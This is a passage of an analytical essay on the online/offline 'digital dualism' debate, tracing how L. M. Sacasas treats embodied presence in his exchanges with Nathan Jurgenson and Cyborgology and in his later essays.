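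Carr objected mainly to Jurgenson's method. He said Jurgenson had used an unfinished idea as a "critical bludgeon" against particular books without showing how it applied to them, and that the definition had since grown so vague that it meant almost nothing. Sacasas suggested that the Cyborgology writers might read the books closely. He was more generous about motives, telling Boaz that each side seemed to be defending realities or people it thought were in danger of being marginalized.

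### How much the preference proves

Even if everybody would choose the visit, that would show only that a visit differs from the alternatives and that people value the difference. Jurgenson's theory, mild augmented reality, already includes the claim that the digital and the physical have different properties, so he could choose the visit every time without changing his theory.

Sacasas's example separates being together from being apart, rather than online from offline, which was the distinction under debate. He would also choose meeting in person over a letter or an ordinary telephone call, both of which are offline. Somebody in 1950 would have faced nearly the same choice and probably made it the same way. The example is therefore good evidence that embodied presence matters, but weak evidence about the internet.

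The word "everybody" is doubtful, too. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci studied a related question in 2007 and 2008 by surveying students in an introductory social science course at a public university in the mid-Atlantic United States. She reported in *Who Acquires Friends Through Social Media and Why?* (2010) that, of 617 users of social networking sites who gave complete answers, 317 (51 percent) thought online friendship was not possible and 300 thought it was. Both groups kept in touch weekly with about 15 friends on average, so the doubters weren't simply the more sociable half. Sacasas had quoted the finding on The Frailest Thing in 2012.

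The even split does not refute Sacasas, because Tufekci asked about friendships that begin online, and a student may believe in those and still want to meet the friend. The students' reasons are more useful. Of the doubters who gave a reason, 40 percent mentioned lack of trust, which is unlikely to be a problem with one's own brother. But 30 percent said they needed to meet face to face, and another 11 percent mentioned body language. One student thought closeness requires "physically being in the same place", which is very nearly Sacasas's argument.

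The students on the other side most often said that it helps not to be physically present. About 31 percent of those who explained their belief found it easier to be open when nobody could see them, or liked not being judged on their looks. In *Who Makes New Friends Online?*, a post on her blog Technosociology, Tufekci wrote that these students did not seem to regard online talk as inferior or as a substitute for social skills. For them, some confidences might be better shared by letter, even with somebody they love. In a passage that Boesel reprinted on Cyborgology in August 2012, Tufekci similarly wrote that some things are better discussed by email, but "sometimes you need to be able to hold out a hand".

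Tufekci and Matthew Brashears later treated the difference as a lasting disposition, which they called cyberasociality, an inability or unwillingness to relate to people through social media as one does in person. *Are we all equally at home socializing online?* (2014) tested a scale for it on two groups of just over 400 students each. Extraversion, neuroticism and offline sociability did not account for it. This result is awkward for both Jurgenson and Sacasas. If some people find online company hollow because of a stable trait, they are probably not all posing, though "The IRL Fetish" might lead a reader to suspect they are. But if the trait varies, what Sacasas finds self-evident may partly reflect his own disposition.

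Davis's post raises a harder case. She quoted a British government report which claimed that some people with autism or muscular dystrophy feel seen as a "normal" human being for the first time online. Davis cringed at the word "normal" and rejected the theory that such people leave their bodies behind. Still, the report describes a drawback of meeting in person that Sacasas's example leaves out, which is that others also judge the body they see. He avoids much of this problem by choosing someone dear and holding all else equal. But all else is seldom equal for someone who finds travel exhausting, and a call may be the better choice even if they would love to visit.

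### Difference without dualism

Boesel gave Cyborgology's fullest answer to how online and offline can differ within one reality. In her August 2012 post, she had imagined a dualist asking what kind of different things they are, if they aren't different worlds, and had admitted she was stuck. She tried again in "Difference Without Dualism", published in three parts between 20 March and 3 April 2013.

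In the first part, on The Society Pages, she argued that there is one objective reality, and that experiences are real things within it but don't determine what it is like. Suppose her co-author finds her comment on a draft harsh and she doesn't. Both experiences are real, but neither settles whether the comment was harsh. Her reply to Carr was therefore that a theory can take people's feelings seriously without treating them as a guide to what exists. This argument works less well for the visit. When someone finds a reunion fuller than a call, the question is mostly about the experience itself, and it is hard to say what further fact the experience could get wrong.

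She also objected to Carr's claim that the offline existed before the online. Before the online existed, she wrote, things were simply "not-online". But that is close to what Sacasas had called the absolute offline, so her correction changes Carr's wording but not his point.

The second part, *Difference Without Dualism, Pt 2 (of 3)* (2013), distinguishes between three pairs of words that her colleagues had used interchangeably. Atoms and bits are materials with different properties. "Physical" and "digital" describe objects and interfaces, which have different affordances, meaning they let people do different things. "Offline" and "online" describe how directly something is connected to the web. She had wanted to discard the last pair, but Bickford and Jurgenson persuaded her that it was useful. In her terms, a visit and a Skype call differ largely in their affordances, since friends can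 see and hear each other in both but only a visitor can help wash the dishes.

In *Difference Without Dualism, Part III (of 3)* (2013), Boesel borrowed from intersectionality, a theory that Kimberlé Crenshaw began to develop in response to a 1976 court case. Black women had sued General Motors for discrimination and lost, because the company had hired white women and Black men. Crenshaw argued that neither "women" nor "Black people" captures what happens to somebody who is both. Boesel offered a rough draft of a similar approach to presence, in which a guest who is texting at a party is present where the party and the text conversation intersect, rather than absent.

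She also wanted the theory to describe differences between experiences without ranking them. A theory that forbade ranking would not help someone choosing between a call and a visit, because that choice requires it. But in her second part she had allowed that each medium may suit some situations better than others. That is enough for Sacasas's example, which concerns a single situation, a reunion with someone he has missed.

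## The body in Sacasas's later writing

Sacasas wrote repeatedly about the digital dualism debate until 2014 and about the body for much longer, but seldom about both in one piece. Some time after March 2013, in *Being-With Technology*, he tried to move the debate forward. He had been reading an essay by the philosopher Carl Mitcham about whether humanity or technology comes first in their relationship. Mitcham thought it too easy to answer that each shapes the other. Parents and children have a mutual relationship, as do husbands and wives, but that doesn't explain how the two relationships differ. Mitcham therefore described three attitudes towards technology: ancient scepticism, the optimism of the Renaissance and Enlightenment, and Romantic uneasiness.

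Sacasas wrote that the passage immediately reminded him of digital dualism, and that "online" and "offline" could replace Mitcham's terms without spoiling the sense. Once everybody agrees that the two affect each other, it is more interesting to describe the forms their relationship takes. This is a fair criticism of Jurgenson's formula that digital and material realities "co-construct each other". But Sacasas only asked whether such a description might be useful, and Mitcham's three attitudes would not have provided it, because they are attitudes to the internet rather than relations between life online and life offline. Sacasas's own five scales were a better start, but he did not mention the body.

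### Reasons to disconnect

Jurgenson wrote again about people who log off in "The Disconnectionists", a 2013 essay for *The New Inquiry*. According to the Sydney Review of Books, he criticized the "digital detox" as a moralizing self-deception with a "purifying ideology". He made a similar charge in "The IRL Fetish", that people step away from the internet to feel real.

Sacasas had long meant to write about the essay, and in *Why We Disconnect Matters* (2014) he approached it through an article by Evgeny Morozov in *The New Republic*. Morozov distrusted digital detoxes too, because many advocates tell people to unplug for a day or a week so that they can return to their distractions with more energy. Sacasas compared this to the medieval carnival, which helped preserve the rules by letting people break them briefly.

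Morozov disagreed with Jurgenson about what to blame. He thought that Jurgenson and Alexis Madrigal, who had written a piece similarly suspicious of unplugging, criticized it as if nobody had a good reason to distrust constant connection. He argued that social media companies manufacture addiction, as the makers of gambling machines do, and he wanted people to disconnect to sabotage them. Sacasas sided with Morozov. He found Jurgenson and Madrigal most useful on the self-righteousness of some critics, but he thought the net effect of their work, "perhaps unintended", was to suggest that there was no real problem.

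This complaint is about the impression Jurgenson leaves, and he had already told Carr that he did not deny the tension people feel. Still, Morozov asked who gains when nobody logs off, a question missing from "The IRL Fetish," where Jurgenson had asked who gains when somebody calls offline life more real.

### A week without a signal

Later in 2014 Sacasas spent several days in western North Carolina with no phone signal or internet. He described the trip in *Unplugged*, which introduced the disconnection paradox. People who set out to disconnect expect some benefit, so they keep checking whether they are getting it. They think about what they are missing, or judge the week by what they didn't do, so connection still defines the experience. Sacasas believed he had escaped this because he had not planned to disconnect, and had even been disappointed that he couldn't go on writing. Once there,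 he wrote, he did not think about being connected or disconnected.

In November 2012 he had wondered whether noticing that one is offline is itself a way of being online. His partial answer now was that the problem mainly affects people who make disconnection their goal. He suggested two remedies. The better one, which he took from Morozov, is to arrange ordinary life so that nobody needs enforced breaks. Where that is unrealistic, he thought people could make the breaks so regular that they stop noticing them. Someone who puts the phone in a drawer every Sunday may eventually do it without thinking. That seems plausible, but his own week doesn't support it, because it worked by accident rather than habit.

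He then described how walking, swimming and paddling had left him sore but relieved the tension he usually carried in his back, shoulders, neck and jaw. He wrote that a day at a computer is sedentary whether a person spends it on cat videos or a research paper, and that "embodied creatures" have limits and do well only under certain conditions. He had approached the same idea in *The Lifestream Stops* (2013) through E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live in separate rooms and communicate through a machine. One of them walks up and down a railway platform until he is tired, and so recovers the meaning of "near" and "far".

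The argument in "Unplugged" differs from the one for meeting face to face because it concerns what happens to a single body, whether or not anyone else is there. It also has little to do with the internet. Sacasas traced his stiffness to sitting "in front of a computer or with a book", and he acknowledged that critics had complained about factories and office cubicles long before. Jurgenson could not have called this dualism, but someone could accept the whole argument and still spend as much time at a computer by using a standing desk.

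A commenter named Mark had done that. He had grown up on a Midwestern farm, called himself an anti-romantic, and got more relief from a massage therapist than from any exercise. Sacasas replied that there is "no one generic version" of embodied existence, and that age, health and injury all matter. The concession was useful because his comparison of a visit with a call had held these factors equal.

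Sacasas also thought that moderate danger had done him good. He had come within two feet of a rattlesnake and walked a narrow trail above a 300-foot drop. He was tempted to argue, in the manner of Merleau-Ponty, that such places demand fuller engagement with one's surroundings, and he connected this idea with Albert Borgmann's advice to accept certain "troubles" in principle. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and that many people face danger without choosing it.

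Sacasas also addressed the charge that disconnecting is a luxury. He recalled Neil Postman's remark that people gave up walking for cars and then invented a machine to simulate walking. Sacasas added that walking was free but treadmills cost money, and that companies now sell disconnection in the same way. He concluded that more people should have access to disconnection.

### Cruelty without a body

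In *Waiting for Socrates* (2014), a post about why people are so unpleasant online, Sacasas used the term "digital dualism" as Jurgenson did. One cause he listed was people's assumption that they are not really racists or misogynists but "just play one on Twitter". This may be the best use of the term in the debate, because people who disown what they post have an obvious motive for treating what happens online as unreal. Jurgenson had mostly applied the term to critics who worried about the internet, and he had trouble showing that they believed in two realities.

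In the same post Sacasas blamed "the abstraction of the body from the context of communication". Drawing on Walter Ong, a historian of speech and writing, he argued that social media combine the weaknesses of speech and writing. People write, so they cannot see each other's faces, but they answer almost as fast as in conversation, so they don't stop to think. The two explanations are compatible. People's online conduct is fully their own, and the medium makes some kinds of conduct more likely. This view is very close to Jurgenson's mild augmented reality.

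Six years later, Sacasas (2020) wrote *The Analog City and the Digital City*, an essay for *The New Atlantis* about how digital media change American politics. In it he again counted the missing body among the causes of online hostility, along with the immediacy of digital exchanges and the contact they create between rival groups. He borrowed the image of two cities from Saint Augustine, whose City of God and City of Man share the same roads and markets. So although the title sounds dualist, the citizens of Sacasas's two cities live in one public sphere and differ in the habits and loyalties that media have given them.

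Sacasas wrote that time and place structure the experience of "embodied creatures", and that phones have made the link between presence and place optional. A person can be "here" in body "but there in speech or vision". He thought this had political effects, because people may feel most loyal to a community with no location, while their ties to the nation weaken.

Sacasas drew on Walter Benjamin's 1939 essay on art and reproduction to explain the moral effects of encountering people digitally. Benjamin argued that even a perfect copy lacks the original's unique existence in one place. Sacasas said he could tear up a reproduction of a Rembrandt without much hesitation, but not the original, and likewise might "tear into a digital reproduction of a person" whom he would treat better face to face. In his view, a digital copy of someone does not prompt the moral recognition that their bodily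 presence does.

The analogy explains the temptation to insult people online better than it describes the insult itself, because tearing a print leaves the painting unharmed, while an online insult reaches the person. Forgetting this is the mistake Sacasas called digital dualism in 2014, so he still held the idea but no longer used the term. The claim that presence encourages respect also fits badly with a point he took from Ong earlier in the essay, that face-to-face encounters tend to resemble combat and that writing tempered them.

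### Are people disembodied online?

Sacasas described the body's part in online life in different ways. In "Nine Theses Regarding the Culture of Digital Media", posted around 2019, he contrasted the "embodied presence" of speech with the "disembodied immediacy" of digital communication. But in an August 2022 conversation with Zhu, host of the podcast *Hope in Source*, he said that online experience "isn't really disembodied", since he was doing something with his body even as they talked. He explained that the difference lies in what people do with their bodies and whether they push them into the background. This is the better account because it explains what a video call lacks while recognizing that the callers have bodies.

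By then his interest had spread from people to things. In a newsletter essay, "The Stuff of Life", he compared printed books with an e-reader. A book on his shelf reminds him of its argument, where he read it and who gave it to him, whereas an e-reader looks the same whatever he is reading. When he repeated the comparison on the podcast, Zhu suggested that designers could build something similar into software, for example by letting readers attach photographs of where they read. Sacasas answered that this would take effort, while a printed book gathers associations through ordinary use. Later in the conversation he said that material things help anchor a person's memories, because people are "bodies in space" as well as minds.

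In an interview with Zachary Davis for the magazine *Wayfare*, Sacasas called the body "a very important point of analysis" and said that one theological pillar of his work is that "the body is good and its limitations are good." He based this on Christian teachings about creation, the incarnation and the resurrection. In "Unplugged" he had treated bodily limits as facts that people harm their health by ignoring. In the interview he treated them as part of a gift, and argued that people should not assume they ought to overcome them. A reader who doesn't share his faith can accept the argument about health, but will probably need some other reason to accept that bodily limits are part of a gift.

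### What he had written before July 2012

Sacasas had written about both the body and digital dualism before he replied to "The IRL Fetish". In *Creatures of Technological Habit*, posted on 19 April 2012, he said he was "sympathetic" to the Cyborgology critique and agreed that there is one reality with digital and material dimensions. He suggested that digital dualism might rest on the older dualism of mind and body. He countered both by pointing out that people use their bodies to update Facebook, send a tweet or search the internet. Jenny Davis made much the same argument on Cyborgology nine months later.

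Most of the post is about habit. When his wife tossed him a running shoe, he trapped it with his foot as he would a football, though he had not played for years. He argued that phones and laptops train the body in the same way, so what people call addiction may be partly a bodily habit. He drew on Henri Bergson, Merleau-Ponty, Hubert Dreyfus and Charles Taylor. He was therefore returning to an old interest when he recommended Merleau-Ponty to a reader in March 2013. In April 2012 he had accused digital dualists of forgetting the body, but in 2013 he reversed his argument and made the same accusation against anyone who saw no difference between online and offline.

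Sacasas gave a fuller account of bodily presence in *Presence Emerges*, on 1 May 2012. Sherry Turkle had published an article in *The New York Times* about the decline of conversation, and critics had attacked it. One response, Cyborgology's *Sherry Turkle's Chronic Digital Dualism Problem* (2012), appeared within days. Sacasas agreed with the critics that people who text can still talk, but he wanted to know what happens when someone brings a phone into a particular conversation.

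His answer relied on Merleau-Ponty's idea that people perceive things according to what they can do and are about to do. To someone holding a hammer, things start to look like things to hit. In conversation, each person reads the other's eyes, hands and posture, mostly without noticing, and presence emerges from this mutual reading. If one of them keeps glancing at a phone, those signals no longer mean what the other expects, and the conversation feels out of step. The post explains far more than Sacasas's March 2013 post, which offered only the phrase "the fullness of embodied presence". *The New Inquiry* also ran a version of the later post, as *Circle of Presence*.

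That phrase came from *Suffering, Joy, and Incarnate Presence*, a Christmas post Sacasas published on 23 December 2012. In it he quoted the New Testament letters in which John says he would rather visit than use pen and ink. He was thinking about the Newtown school shooting and his unease at the urge to post a reaction to it. After a tragedy, he argued, words lead people to look for explanations too soon, whereas someone who is physically there can stay silent or offer a touch. He linked this to the doctrine that God took on a body because words were not enough. The post is too late to show what he believed before the exchange, but it shows that the phrase had a religious source. But he added that pen and ink were "no less authentic, no less real", a caution he may well have picked up from arguing with Jurgenson.

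### Signs of influence

| Text | Date | Does he discuss the body? | Does he mention Jurgenson or the debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Creatures of Technological Habit" | April 2012 | At length | Credits Cyborgology with "digital dualism" |
| "Presence Emerges" | May 2012 | At length | No |
| "Suffering, Joy, and Incarnate Presence" | December 2012 | At length | No |
| "The Lifestream Stops" | 2013 | At length | No |
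| "Online/Offline/No Line" | March 2013 | Briefly | Both, throughout |
| "Being-With Technology" | After March 2013 | No | The debate |
| "Why We Disconnect Matters" | 2014 | No | Jurgenson |
| "Unplugged" | 2014 | At length | Jurgenson, once |
| "Waiting for Socrates" | 2014 | Briefly | Uses "digital dualism" |
| "The Analog City and the Digital City" | 2020 | At several points | No |

The dates show that Sacasas's interest in the body did not begin with the exchange. His references to Jurgenson in 2013 and 2014 don't support that origin either, because he mostly discussed Jurgenson in posts where he said little about the body. In "Unplugged" he named Jurgenson only as the source of the word "disconnectionists".

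It is unclear whether the debate led Sacasas to Borgmann, though it may have given him a reason to use Borgmann more. He had not yet read Borgmann's book on information in July 2012, but by October he was using Borgmann's "focal things" against Jurgenson. Sacasas's debt to the social critic Ivan Illich is clearer. Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* inspired the name of Sacasas's newsletter, *The Convivial Society*, and Sacasas told Davis that a convivial society works at a scale and pace that suit "embodied human beings". He had cited Illich on the body years earlier, in a post on the scholar Marcel Jousse, for his observation that students in Jewish and Koranic schools memorized texts by rocking as they read aloud.

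The disconnection paradox is the best evidence of Jurgenson's influence. Sacasas reached the problem behind it while working out his five scales, which he had begun in response to a suggestion from Jurgenson. The *Wayfare* interview likely shows the influence too. In it, Sacasas said that people who carry cameras everywhere may look at a view and think of posting it on Instagram, even if they never take the picture. He had already written in May 2012 that a camera changes how its holder sees. Jurgenson's "Facebook Eye", which Sacasas cited that November, added the imagined audience.

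Sacasas gave the debate little credit. In his farewell post, shortly before he announced an e-book, *The Best of "The Frailest Thing"*, he was grateful for "valuable and engaging conversations and debates" but named none of them. When Davis asked how he became interested in technology, he began with a book by the sociologist Craig Gay, which had led him to Lewis Mumford, Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul.

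Jurgenson does not seem to have changed his mind either. His book *The Social Photo* (2019) develops his idea of documentary vision and again argues against digital dualism.
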